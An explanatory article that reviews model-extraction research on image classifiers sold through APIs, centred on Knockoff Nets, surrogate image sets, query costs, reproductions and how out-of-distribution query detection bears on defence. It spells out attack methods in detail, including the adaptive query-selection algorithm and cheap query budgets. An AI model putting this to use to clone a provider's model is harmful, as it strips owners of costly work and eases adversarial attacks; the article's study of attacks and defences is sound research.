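# Copying image classifiers with public surrogate datasets, and detecting the attack by its out-of-distribution queries

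## Image classifiers behind an API and how they are copied

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a species of bird or a type of traffic sign. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled example images by adjusting millions of numerical parameters. A company that has built a good classifier often keeps it on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends an image, and the service returns a prediction. The customer sees neither the parameters nor the training images.

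Model stealing, or model extraction, means rebuilding such a classifier from its predictions. The attacker sends images to the classifier, called the victim model, and trains a second classifier, the clone, on the victim's predictions. (Papers also call the clone a "knockoff", "substitute" or "surrogate model".) *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) showed that the images need not come from the victim's task. For example, a clone of a bird classifier can learn from the victim's predictions on ordinary photographs of furniture, vehicles and dogs. Most defences against this attack try to exploit the difference between the attacker's images and those that honest customers would send.

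### What the API returns and what the owner can lose

The most detailed prediction for a task with K classes is a list of K probabilities that add up to 1. A classifier for three birds might return 0.7 for sparrow, 0.2 for wren and 0.1 for finch. The full list is called a soft label, and the word "sparrow" alone is a hard label. Commercial services often return something in between. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) reported in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* that Clarifai, an image-recognition company, returned the ten most probable classes, while Google Cloud Vision returned up to 20 out of more than 10,000.

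Probabilities can give away a great deal. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML and found that all four returned precise probabilities along with the class. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature, this is enough to recover the model itself. With inputs x, weights w and a constant β, the model's probability p satisfies

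log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

so each query yields one linear equation. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries will almost always determine them. Using 650 queries, Tramèr and colleagues built a copy of a digit classifier on Amazon's service that agreed with the original on every input they tested. (They had trained the victim in their own account.)

This method does not work on deep networks. When Orekondy and colleagues tried it on image classifiers, the results were no better than chance. Attackers therefore settle for copying what an image classifier does instead of trying to recover its exact parameters.

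The owner's first loss is commercial. Training a classifier takes a large set of images, people to label them, and much trial and error. Some labels are expensive because they require experts, such as the trained clinicians who grade retinal scans for diabetic eye disease. A clone captures much of the value of that work for the price of the queries, which Orekondy and colleagues put at $1 to $2 per thousand for image-recognition services in 2018. At that rate, the 60,000 queries in their main experiments would have cost $60 to $120. Whoever holds the clone can stop paying for predictions or open a competing service. Tramèr and colleagues also describe a provider that trains customers' models cheaply and counts on later query fees to recover the cost, but a customer who extracts the model avoids those fees.

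A clone also creates security risks. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, point out that it helps attackers craft adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give wrong answers. It can also leak information about the training data.

### Training on another model's outputs

The training step borrows from knowledge distillation, a technique that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015. A small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". In ordinary distillation the student minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

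loss = λ₁ · CE(true label, student) + λ₂ · CE(softened teacher, softened student)

CE stands for cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. Softening means dividing a network's raw class scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the less likely classes count for more in the comparison.

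A model thief works with less. As Orekondy and colleagues note, the attacker has neither the true labels nor the teacher's raw scores, and trains the clone on images from a different source than the teacher's. What remains is the plain cross-entropy between the victim's probabilities yₖ and the clone's probabilities ŷₖ:

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ

Suppose the victim returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three birds, and the clone, early in training, returns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is 0.99. Training lowers it towards its minimum of 0.80, which the clone reaches only when its three probabilities equal the victim's. If the victim returns only the hard label "sparrow", the loss becomes −log ŷ for that class, and the clone learns nothing about the relative odds of wren and finch.

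Papers usually judge a clone by its relative accuracy, which is its accuracy on test images from the victim's task divided by the victim's accuracy on the same images. In one of Orekondy and colleagues' experiments, the victim classified 78.8% of its test images correctly and the clone 75.4%, a relative accuracy of 0.96×. Relative accuracy doesn't correct for guessing. With five equally common classes, random guessing scores 20%, so a clone that guesses at random still reaches 0.34× if the victim's accuracy is 58.1%. With 256 such classes, guessing scores only about 0.4%. A high relative accuracy also doesn't mean that the clone makes the same mistakes as the victim. Tramèr and colleagues observed that a copy can predict the true labels better than the original and still often disagree with it.

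Training a clone works very well when the attacker has the right images. When Orekondy and colleagues queried four victims with the victims' own training images, the clones reached 0.92 to 1.05 times the victims' accuracy. A clone can outperform its victim because soft labels discourage overfitting. The attacker's main difficulty is finding such images.

### The image sets in the experiments

In most experiments, the service being copied is a network that the researchers trained themselves on a public image set. They take the attacker's queries from another public set, usually ImageNet or OpenImages, which are both large and varied. The version of ImageNet common in these papers has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. OpenImages has about 9 million from the photo-sharing site Flickr, of which Orekondy and colleagues used some 550,000.

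The victims' training sets tend to be narrower:

- Caltech256 covers 256 kinds of everyday object in about 30,000 images.
- CUBS200 covers 200 species of bird, with only about 30 training images for each.
- Diabetic5 consists of about 35,000 retinal scans, which clinicians graded from 0 (no diabetic retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form).
- GTSRB is a German set of traffic signs in 43 classes, with about 39,000 training images.
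- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each only 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and often supplies the queries against a CIFAR-10 victim.

### The data-limited attacker

An attacker with plenty of labelled images from the victim's task could train a classifier on them instead of copying the victim's. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore assume a data-limited attacker, who lacks a sizeable set of images that represent the task. This attacker can send any image and read the output, but does not know the victim's parameters, architecture or training data. In Orekondy and colleagues' setting, the attacker also does not know what the classes mean, and might see a probability of 0.7 for class 17 without knowing that class 17 is a sparrow. The attacker can freely use public images, and can start the clone from a public network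 already trained on ImageNet.

Papers still commonly assume that attackers lack access to the victim's proprietary data. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes attackers as typically having little or no access to it. This seems reasonable for retinal scans but less so for birds, since anyone can collect unlabelled bird photographs, and an attacker who cannot name the species still gains from a victim that labels them cheaply. Atli and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic because search engines and data vendors can supply unlabelled images from any domain.

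The attacker's lack of data matters to the defender because it affects what the queries look like. An image is in-distribution if it is the kind of image the owner trained the victim on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For a classifier of dog breeds, a new photograph of a beagle is in-distribution and a photograph of a cat is OOD. This doesn't depend on who sends the image, since a careless customer may upload a cat and an attacker may upload a beagle.

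Kariyappa and Qureshi state the owner's aim as a constrained optimisation problem. The owner wants to minimise the clone's expected accuracy on the task while keeping the victim's accuracy on in-distribution images above a threshold T. Without the constraint the problem would be trivial, because the owner could prevent copying by returning only nonsense.

### Where the queries come from

Data-limited attackers can alter a few real examples, borrow unrelated public images, or generate images from scratch. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, altered real examples in an attack published in 2017. Their attacker starts with a very small seed set, for instance ten images of each handwritten digit, obtains hard labels from the victim and trains a first clone. The attacker then computes how the clone's output for the assigned label changes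 with each pixel. The table of these rates of change is the Jacobian matrix, J. Each pixel moves by a small fixed step λ in the direction of its sign:

x′ = x + λ · sign(J[label])

The victim labels the new images, the clone trains again, and the cycle repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds. This method is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA). Papernot and colleagues had first tried random noise as queries, but the clones failed to learn from it. They wanted a clone good enough for crafting adversarial examples rather than an accurate classifier, and a network on the MetaMind service misclassified 84% of the examples they made. *D-ADD* notes that clones of this type are much less accurate than those from other attacks.

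A surrogate dataset is a set of public images, separate from the victim's training data, that the attacker sends unmodified, so the attack needs no seeds. The attacker pairs the images with the victim's outputs to form the transfer set, then trains the clone on it. Copycat CNN (2018) used unlabelled natural images this way, and Atli and colleagues group it with attacks whose images are close to the victim's domain. Knockoff Nets, which first circulated in December 2018 and appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2019, draws images from large general collections, either at random or guided by the victim's earlier predictions. It remains a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two extraction attacks.

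The remaining option is to use no real images. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, alongside the clone. The clone is trained to match the victim's outputs, while the generator is trained to produce images on which the two disagree. Improving the generator requires knowing how the victim's output changes with the image, which the API does not provide. The attacker estimates this by sending slightly altered versions of each image and comparing the outputs. This takes many queries, and the default budget is 30 million.

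Kariyappa and colleagues compared these approaches on four victim models, including one trained on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and one trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives the clones' relative accuracy.

| Victim's training data | Surrogate images, with their source | JBDA, 100 seeds | Generator | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.52× (MNIST, handwritten digits) | 0.69× | 0.91× | 0.41× |
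| SVHN | 0.97× (CIFAR-10) | 0.18× | 0.99× | 0.82× |
| GTSRB | 0.92× (CIFAR-10) | 0.13× | 0.91× | 0.19× |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89× (CIFAR-100) | 0.27× | 0.97× | 0.11× |

The surrogate images worked well on every victim except FashionMNIST, where the queries were handwritten digits. The generator looks best overall, but it used 30 million queries per victim, while the surrogate images used 50,000 or 60,000. At $1 to $2 per thousand queries, the generator attack would cost $30,000 to $60,000 per victim, so public images are much cheaper for an attacker who pays by the query. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also contrasts the millions of queries used by generator attacks with the thousands used by Knockoff Nets.

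### How papers measure detection

A detector of OOD queries scores how unfamiliar each image is, often using the classifier's confidence, and flags the query if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attack queries it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest queries it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one means little without the other. Some papers replace the false positive rate with the true negative rate, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.

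The share of flagged queries that are hostile also depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose the same detector handles 60,000 queries from an attacker and a million from honest customers. It flags 54,000 of the attacker's queries and 50,000 of the honest ones, so nearly half of the flagged queries come from honest customers.

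## How Knockoff Nets builds a clone from unrelated images

A Knockoff Nets attacker builds a transfer set from public images and trains a clone on it. Orekondy and colleagues judged the attack by the clone's accuracy on the victim's test images and by the number of queries needed to reach that accuracy.

### Choosing a pool of images

The attacker chooses a large, fixed pool of images at the start and draws every query from it. The pools in the experiments included ImageNet and the OpenImages subset, which has about 2,000 images from each of 600 categories. A third pool, which the paper calls D² (for "dataset of datasets"), combined ImageNet, OpenImages and the training images of all four victims, totaling 2.2 million images.

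The paper calls the D² setting a closed world because the victim's training images are somewhere in the pool, though the attacker doesn't know which ones. With ImageNet or OpenImages alone, the attacker works in an open world, where the pool and the victim share classes only by coincidence. The open world fits a data-limited attacker, while the closed world is an extreme case, useful for measuring how much an attacker could gain by finding the right images in a huge collection.

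Orekondy and colleagues counted by hand how many of each victim's classes also appear in the open-world pools. They counted two labels as a match if they meant the same thing or if the pool's label was a type of the victim's, such as "Maltese dog" for "dog". ImageNet covers 108 of the 256 object classes in Caltech256, and OpenImages covers 114. ImageNet covers only 2 of the 200 bird species in CUBS200, and OpenImages covers 1. Neither pool covers any of the five grades of diabetic eye disease.

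These counts understate how closely a pool can relate to a task. CUBS200 has three hummingbird species, but ImageNet groups all hummingbirds into one class, so none of the three counts toward the overlap. ImageNet also has classes for jays, robins, chickadees and albatrosses. With an overlap of 1%, the attacker has almost no labelled examples of the right species, but a random sample of ImageNet will still include a fair number of birds.

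### Random queries and the training step

The simplest way to use a pool is to draw images from it at random, without repeats. This random strategy needs no labels and doesn't use the victim's earlier predictions. However, it may waste much of the query budget on images that have little to do with the task, such as hundreds of dog photos sent to a bird classifier.

The clone begins as a public network already trained on ImageNet. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss from the sparrow example over the transfer set. The victim's probabilities act as weights in that loss, so a class with a probability of 0.7 counts seven times as much as a class with 0.1. As Orekondy and colleagues note, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The reason is that the loss splits into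 two parts:

loss = H(y) + KL(y ‖ ŷ)

Here y is the victim's prediction and ŷ is the clone's. H(y) is the entropy of y, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. The clone doesn't affect H(y), so training can reduce only the KL term. In the sparrow example, H(y) is 0.80, which is why the loss could not fall below that value.

The attack used the same training settings against every victim, making 100 passes through the transfer set and cutting the step size to a tenth after the first 60. Fixed settings make the attack more realistic, because an attacker who doesn't know the victim's task has no test images to tune them with.

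### Results with random queries

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz trained four victims, one each on Caltech256, CUBS200, Diabetic5 and Indoor67. Indoor67 is a set of about 15,600 photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene, such as gyms and casinos. The victims and the clones in the main experiments were all ResNet-34 networks, a common design with 34 layers. Each of these clones was trained on 60,000 queries. The table gives each clone's accuracy on the victim's test images, with its relative accuracy in brackets. Results for the adaptive strategy, which chooses images using the victim's earlier predictions, come after the random results.

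| | Caltech256 | Indoor67 | CUBS200 | Diabetic5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 78.8% | 74.9% | 76.5% | 58.1% |
| Victim's classes found in ImageNet | 42% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| ImageNet, random | 75.4% (0.96×) | 66.5% (0.89×) | 68.0% (0.89×) | 47.7% (0.82×) |
| ImageNet, adaptive | 76.2% (0.97×) | 69.9% (0.93×) | 69.7% (0.91×) | 44.6% (0.77×) |
| OpenImages, random | 73.6% (0.93×) | 69.9% (0.93×) | 65.6% (0.86×) | 47.0% (0.81×) |
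| OpenImages, adaptive | 74.2% (0.94×) | 70.2% (0.94×) | 70.1% (0.92×) | 47.7% (0.82×) |
| D² (closed world), random | 76.6% (0.97×) | 68.3% (0.91×) | 68.3% (0.89×) | 48.9% (0.84×) |
| D² (closed world), adaptive | 82.7% (1.05×) | 76.3% (1.02×) | 74.7% (0.98×) | 48.3% (0.83×) |

With random queries from ImageNet or OpenImages, the clones reached 0.81 to 0.96 times the victims' accuracy. The bird classifier's clone named the right species for 68.0% of the test images, compared with the victim's 76.5%, although ImageNet has labels for only two of the 200 species. The attack didn't use even those labels, so the clone learned the species only from the victim's probabilities.

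The retinal result is weaker than its 0.82× suggests, because guessing alone scores 20%. The victim beats guessing by 38.1 percentage points. The clone, trained on photographs of everyday objects, beats it by 27.7, or about 73% of the victim's margin. For birds, where guessing scores 0.5%, the same calculation gives 89%.

A clone can learn classes that are missing from its transfer set. Caltech256 has a class for the cartoon character Homer Simpson, which ImageNet lacks, yet Orekondy and colleagues report that the clone recognised 92% of the test images in that class. They also found that clones of the Caltech256 and Indoor67 classifiers did better on classes that the pool covered but exceeded 70% accuracy on the others too.

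The training pairs behind these results look like nonsense to a person. The victim has to divide its probability among its own classes whatever the image shows, and it gave one ImageNet picture an 81% probability of being Homer Simpson and 7% of being a refrigerator. The clone probably succeeds because such predictions still depend on the image's colours, shapes and textures, so tens of thousands of varied images together show which visual features the victim associates with each class. The clone's mistakes fit this explanation. For example, it rated one picture of Homer Simpson as slightly more likely to be Superman, another cartoon figure.

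Switching between ImageNet and OpenImages changed relative accuracy by at most 0.04. Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large and diverse set of images makes a good transfer set. Two datasets are weak evidence for that claim, especially since both are mainly everyday photographs.

### How much depends on pretraining

Both the victims and the clones started from networks already trained on ImageNet, which was also one of the image pools. Part of the clones' success could have come from this shared starting point, so Orekondy and colleagues tested that possibility on smaller victims that they trained from scratch.

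One of these victims classified the handwritten digits of MNIST. Clones that also started from scratch reached 0.98× with every image pool tested, including pictures of clothing and Japanese characters. Harder tasks depended more on pretraining. After 50,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 victim, a clone reached 46.5% from scratch and 78.9% with pretraining on a different task. The attack can thus work without a pretrained network, but on anything harder than digits, 60,000 queries are enough in large part because the clone starts from one. Pretrained networks are free to download, so this dependence does little to protect model owners.

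### Choosing queries from the victim's predictions

The adaptive strategy learns which parts of the pool are useful, to waste fewer queries than random sampling. It needs a label for every image, but the labels don't have to match the victim's classes. An attacker with unlabelled images could group similar ones automatically instead.

The labels form a tree. For ImageNet, the root is "entity", with 30 broad groups below it and the 1,000 original labels below those. To form the groups, Orekondy and colleagues used a trained network to compute the average features of the images under each label, then clustered labels with similar averages. OpenImages comes with its own hierarchy. In D², the dataset an image came from is an extra level.

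At each step, the attacker's program moves down the tree from the root, choosing one branch at each level until it reaches a label. Every node z has a score H(z), and the program chooses among sibling nodes with these probabilities:

π(z) = exp(H(z)) / Σ exp(H(z′))

The sum covers z and all its siblings. At the start, the scores make every label equally likely. The program draws four images with the chosen label, sends them to the victim and computes a reward r from the response. It then updates the scores along the path it took:

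H(z) ← H(z) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z)) for the chosen node

H(z′) ← H(z′) − α(r − r̄)π(z′) for each of its siblings

Here r̄ is the average reward over the previous 25 steps, and α is 1 divided by the number of times the program has chosen that node. The program becomes more likely to repeat a choice if its reward is above r̄ and less likely if it is below. This is the gradient-bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

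Suppose a node has two branches, "bird" and "dog", both with a score of 0 and hence a probability of 0.5. The program chooses "bird" for the first time, so α is 1, and the reward is 0.4 above average. The score for "bird" rises by 0.4 × 0.5 to 0.2, and the score for "dog" falls to −0.2. The probability of choosing "bird" next time is then about 0.60. (The published paper has a plus sign in the second update, which appears to be a misprint, because both probabilities would then stay at 0.5.)

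The reward can combine up to three quantities, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- Certainty is the victim's highest probability minus its second highest. For the prediction 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.5. A confident prediction suggests that the image resembles the victim's training data.
- Diversity is Σₖ max(0, yₖ − ȳₖ), where yₖ is the victim's probability for class k and ȳₖ is the recent average for that class. If the recent averages were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the same prediction would earn 0.1, because only the second class has risen. This term discourages the program from collecting one class over and over.
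- Loss is the cross-entropy between the victim's prediction and the clone's. It is high for images on which the clone doesn't yet imitate the victim.

The loss reward requires a working clone during querying, so the program trains one in small steps as predictions arrive. After the query budget runs out, the attacker trains a new clone on the complete transfer set, and the published accuracies are for this final clone.

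Rewarding certainty reverses the usual practice in active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling. Active learning methods often select the examples with the least certain predictions, on the assumption that every example belongs to the task. In a pool of mostly unrelated images, an uncertain prediction from the victim more often means that the image is irrelevant. Orekondy and colleagues also tried rewarding uncertainty, which performed worse.

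### A large gain in the closed world, a small one in the open world

The adaptive strategy worked very well when the victim's training images were in the pool. The bird clone needed 60,000 random queries from D² to reach 68.3% accuracy, but only about 10,000 adaptive ones. By 60,000 queries, the adaptive clones of the Caltech256 and Indoor67 victims were more accurate than the victims.

Random sampling gains almost nothing from having the victim's training images in the pool. A random sample of 60,000 from 2.2 million images covers about 2.7% of the pool, so it includes only about 160 of the roughly 6,000 bird images the victim trained on. Orekondy and colleagues inspected the adaptive program's choices over time and found that it first concentrated on labels from the victim's own dataset. Once it had used up those images, it moved on to related ones from elsewhere in the pool, such as ostriches.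 The tree also helped, since a version that chose directly among all 2,129 labels needed twice as many queries to reach 50% accuracy on birds.

The attack still works when the pool contains only part of the victim's data. When the researchers left only a tenth of the victim's images in the pool, accuracy on Caltech256 fell by at most 3%.

In the open world, the benefit of adaptive sampling mostly disappears. It raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of four victims and two pools, but by less than 2 percentage points in five of those. The largest gain was 4.5 points, for birds with OpenImages, where the clone also reached 57% accuracy with two-thirds of the queries that random sampling needed. The paper describes the improvement as consistent across victims, but its table shows a 3.1-point drop in accuracy for the retinal victim with ImageNet.

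The retinal victim was difficult because it gave confident predictions for every image, related or not. The certainty reward was therefore nearly the same for all of them, and the program could learn little from it. Defenders also can't use low confidence to recognise unrelated images when the victim is confident about every image.

Orekondy and colleagues were surprised by how well random sampling worked. It gives a data-limited attacker most of the benefit of the adaptive strategy without requiring labels or feedback. However, the two strategies send the victim different images. A random attacker's queries reflect the pool as a whole. Against the bird classifier, the adaptive strategy drew mainly on ImageNet's birds and other animals, with goldfinches, house finches and juncos among its top choices. The owner of a bird classifier would find these queries less unusual than a random sample,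 even though the strategy is designed to save queries, not to avoid detection.

### Copying a commercial face-analysis API

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz also attacked a commercial service that they had not built and do not name. It finds the faces in an image and returns attributes for each one, with probabilities.

Unrelated images are useless against such a service because it returns nothing when it finds no face. The researchers therefore queried it with faces from CelebA, a public set of about 220,000 celebrity photographs, and with 98,000 faces they cropped from OpenImages. They sampled the images at random and trained two clones, a ResNet-34 and a larger ResNet-101.

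The clones reached 0.76 to 0.82 times the API's accuracy, for about $30 in query fees. Those trained on the more varied OpenImages faces reached 0.82 times on test images from both sources, and the larger network did not clearly help. The researchers had no access to the provider's test data, so they built test sets of about 5,000 images per source, using the API's own annotations after screening them by hand. The ratio may therefore partly measure agreement with the API and not just correctness.

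The experiment is good evidence that copying a real service can be cheap, but it isn't evidence that the service could be copied with unrelated images, because the attackers sent faces to a face classifier and knew what the output classes meant. These queries would have been in-distribution for the provider.

### An independent reproduction

Atli and colleagues repeated the attack in 2019 and 2020 to test whether it threatened realistic systems. They trained five ResNet-34 victims, three on datasets from the original paper, one on GTSRB traffic signs and one on CIFAR-10. They queried the victims with 100,000 random ImageNet images, 100 from each class, and again used pretrained ResNet-34 networks as clones.

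| Victim's training data | Victim | Clone | Relative accuracy | Original result with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 0.97× | 0.96× |
| CUBS200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.91× | 0.89× |
| Diabetic5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0.75× | 0.82× |
| GTSRB | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97× | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93× | – |

The results for objects and birds closely match the originals, although the larger query budget may account for some of the small improvement. The finding also extends to traffic signs, another narrow task. The clone came within about 3 points of the victim, even though ImageNet's labels don't overlap with the 43 sign classes.

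The retinal clone made by Atli and colleagues reached 0.75× its victim's accuracy, against 0.82× for the original clone. They attribute the gap to the transfer sets, which different victims had labelled. The ratios are also a little misleading, because their clone was more accurate than the original (53.5% against 47.7%) but their victim was better by a wider margin (71.1% against 58.1%). The two groups also prepared the data differently. The original test set had 1,000 images spread evenly over the five grades, while Atli and colleagues enlarged the dataset with altered copies of its images and tested on about 21,000. In both experiments, medical scans were the hardest of the tasks to copy with everyday photographs.

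A clone with good average accuracy can still be weak on some classes. The CIFAR-10 clone reached 0.92 to 0.97 times the victim's accuracy on most classes, but only 0.88 times on deer and 0.82 times on horses. The victim had assigned few of the ImageNet images to those two classes, so the clone had few examples of either to learn from.

Atli and colleagues also found that the attack worked less well when the victim returned only hard labels, when the victim was a small network designed for its task instead of a pretrained one, and when the queries were retinal scans instead of varied photographs. They still judged Knockoff Nets the most effective attack on complex networks among attacks that assume as little about the attacker's knowledge.

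### Knockoff Nets as a test for newer work

Researchers still use the attack to test new methods. *DivQAT* (2025), which proposes a defence for networks with low-precision parameters, calls Knockoff Nets simple but more effective than other leading attacks. *CREDIT* (2026) gives owners a way to prove that a suspect model is a copy of theirs. It tests this method against two attacks it considers representative, ordinary distillation and the random strategy from Knockoff Nets, and describes the random attacker as weaker but still realistic.

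Recent experiments with mismatched images don't always produce a good clone. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that includes its own tests, reports an attack on a classifier of colon-tissue images. The queries came from a small version of ImageNet and from microscope images of kidney cells. The clone reached 37% accuracy with soft labels and 40% with hard labels. Both are well above guessing among nine tissue classes, but too low for the clone to be of much use as a replacement for the original service.

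Some experiments with Knockoff Nets use queries that resemble the victim's training data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* runs the attack with adaptive sampling and the loss reward, using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. On three prediction tasks with US census data, the clones agreed with their victims on more than 91% of cases. But the paper splits each dataset into 60% for training the victim, 20% for the attacker's queries and 20% for testing. The queries are therefore in-distribution by design, so a defence that looks for unfamiliar inputs would have nothing to detect.

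## What a surrogate dataset needs for the attack to work

A Knockoff Nets attacker can send images that don't show the victim's classes, but not every image set works. In published experiments, clone accuracy has ranged from 4% to the victim's own accuracy, depending on the queries, the networks and how detailed the victim's predictions are.

### Why unrelated images can teach the task

A soft label describes an image in terms of the victim's classes, even if the image belongs to none of them. Orekondy and colleagues sent an ImageNet picture to their indoor-scene victim, which rated it 38% casino, 35% airport interior and 5% bowling alley. A clone trained on this prediction learns that the picture's visual features count almost equally toward "casino" and "airport" and much less toward anything else, which it could not learn from the hard label "casino" alone.

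The features themselves come largely from pretraining. A pretrained network already turns an image into a list of numbers that reflect its shapes and textures, so the clone mostly has to learn how the victim weighs them. A simplified case shows why the subject of the image can then matter so little. Suppose the victim and the clone share every layer except the last, and the shared layers turn an image x into d features, φ(x). The last layer gives each class k a score wₖ·φ(x) + bₖ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities yₖ. For any two classes j and k,

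log(yⱼ / yₖ) = (wⱼ − wₖ)·φ(x) + (bⱼ − bₖ)

Tramèr and colleagues solved the same equation for logistic regression, with raw inputs instead of features. Each pair of classes has d + 1 unknowns. Each soft label gives one equation per pair, so the predictions on d + 1 images are enough to reproduce the last layer, provided the images' features differ sufficiently. In a ResNet-34, d is 512, so 513 varied photographs of furniture could be enough to copy a bird classifier.

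Real victims are harder to copy because their owners often retrain the earlier layers too, so the features no longer match the public ones. Still, the simplified case suggests that the attack benefits from varied images, features that the clone shares with the victim, and access to the victim's output probabilities. A hard label shows only which class scored highest, so it gives the attacker inequalities instead of equations.

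Experiments confirm that soft labels and pretraining usually make clones more accurate. The reasons are less certain, because the experiments don't separately measure how much a clone gains from class similarities and how much it gains from its pretrained features.

### Diverse images and relevant images

The attack failed most clearly when the queries all looked alike. Atli and colleagues used retinal scans to attack their four victim models trained on subjects other than retinas, and the clones reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy. With ImageNet queries, clones of the same four models reached 70.9% to 94.8%.

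Retinal scans are both uniform and irrelevant to birds or traffic signs, so this result alone doesn't show which property weakened the attack. Other results suggest it was uniformity. ImageNet covers 42% of the Caltech256 victim's classes and none of the traffic-sign victim's, yet Atli and colleagues obtained a relative accuracy of 0.97× against both. Orekondy and colleagues included between 1% and 100% of the victim's data in their D² pool, and random queries worked about equally well whatever the share. That second test is weak because a random sample from such a large pool includes few of the victim's images even when the pool contains all of them.

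Two experiments copied classifiers of small greyscale pictures. Kariyappa and colleagues queried a FashionMNIST clothing classifier with MNIST digits, and the clone reached 0.52×. (Their background discussion gives 0.41×, but their results table lists that figure for random noise.) Orekondy and colleagues did the reverse, copying a digit classifier with clothing pictures, and their clone reached 0.98×. The two groups used different clone networks, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

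A surrogate dataset can work even if it looks unlike the victim's training data. Kariyappa and colleagues' traffic-sign clone reached 0.92× with CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles don't look much like road signs. Random noise reached only 0.19× against the same victim, so the task wasn't trivially easy to copy. Visual difference alone therefore doesn't explain the poor clothing clone, which Kariyappa and colleagues blame on the difference between digits and clothes. The same difference exists when clothing images are used to copy a digit classifier.

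Image complexity is a better explanation. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 victims, varying the clone's network and the source and number of queries. Attacks were more effective when the attacker's images were more complex than the victim's training data, and generally less effective when they were simpler. This fits both greyscale results, since clothing pictures contain more varied shapes and shading than digits. But the queries in these experiments came from CIFAR-10, from CINIC-10, a related public set, or from artificial images meant to resemble the task, so applying the finding to unrelated surrogate images is an extrapolation.

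Oliynyk and colleagues also found that attackers with simpler data tend to overestimate how well their clone works, while those with more complex data tend to underestimate it. A data-limited attacker has no test images from the victim's task, so an attacker who uses digits against a clothing classifier might not notice that the clone is poor.

Relevant images still improve the clone or reduce the number of queries needed. Adaptive queries from a pool that included the victim's own bird images raised the bird clone from 0.89× to 0.98×, and such queries can also make the attack harder to detect. *D-ADD* describes Knockoff Nets as strong when the surrogate dataset closely resembles the training data in content or distribution. The traffic-sign results show that a varied set of photographs can also produce a good clone without that close resemblance.

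### Classes that few queries reach

A surrogate dataset also has to lead the victim to predict a wide range of its classes. Atli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 clone performed worst on deer and horses, two classes that the victim had rarely predicted for the ImageNet queries.

The victim's predictions seem to matter more for the attack than what the images show. As with the Homer Simpson class, the clone's queries contained no tomatoes, yet the Caltech256 victim rated one ImageNet picture as 96% likely to be a tomato. A class missing from the surrogate images can still have plenty of examples in the transfer set, because the victim may assign its label to pictures of other things.

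The evidence that class balance matters comes mainly from the deer and horse classes of a single victim. Atli and colleagues conjecture that an attacker might balance the classes in the transfer set, but they did not test whether this would help. The shortage of examples for some classes is probably worse with hard labels, because a class that never comes first has no examples. With soft labels, the clone can still learn something about horses from an image that the victim rates as 60% dog and 30% horse.

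### A shared starting point

Atli and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by attacking two small victim models, with five and nine layers, that they had trained from scratch. The clones still started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, either ResNet-34 or the older VGG16. The table shows each clone's accuracy, with its relative accuracy in brackets.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 clone | VGG16 clone |
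|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% (0.97×) | 90.1% (0.92×) |
| GTSRB, 5 layers from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% (0.59×) | 56.2% (0.61×) |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% (0.93×) | 82.9% (0.87×) |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% (0.73×) | 64.7% (0.76×) |

Both types of clone did much worse against the victims trained from scratch. The choice of clone network mattered less, and VGG16 did slightly better against these victims. But they also had fewer layers, a different training procedure and lower accuracy than the pretrained victims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

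Shared pretraining isn't strictly necessary. Kariyappa and colleagues trained clones from random weights using surrogate images, and the clones still reached 0.92× on traffic signs and 0.89× on CIFAR-10. Both victims were 20-layer residual networks, smaller relatives of the ResNet-34, and the clones were larger residual networks.

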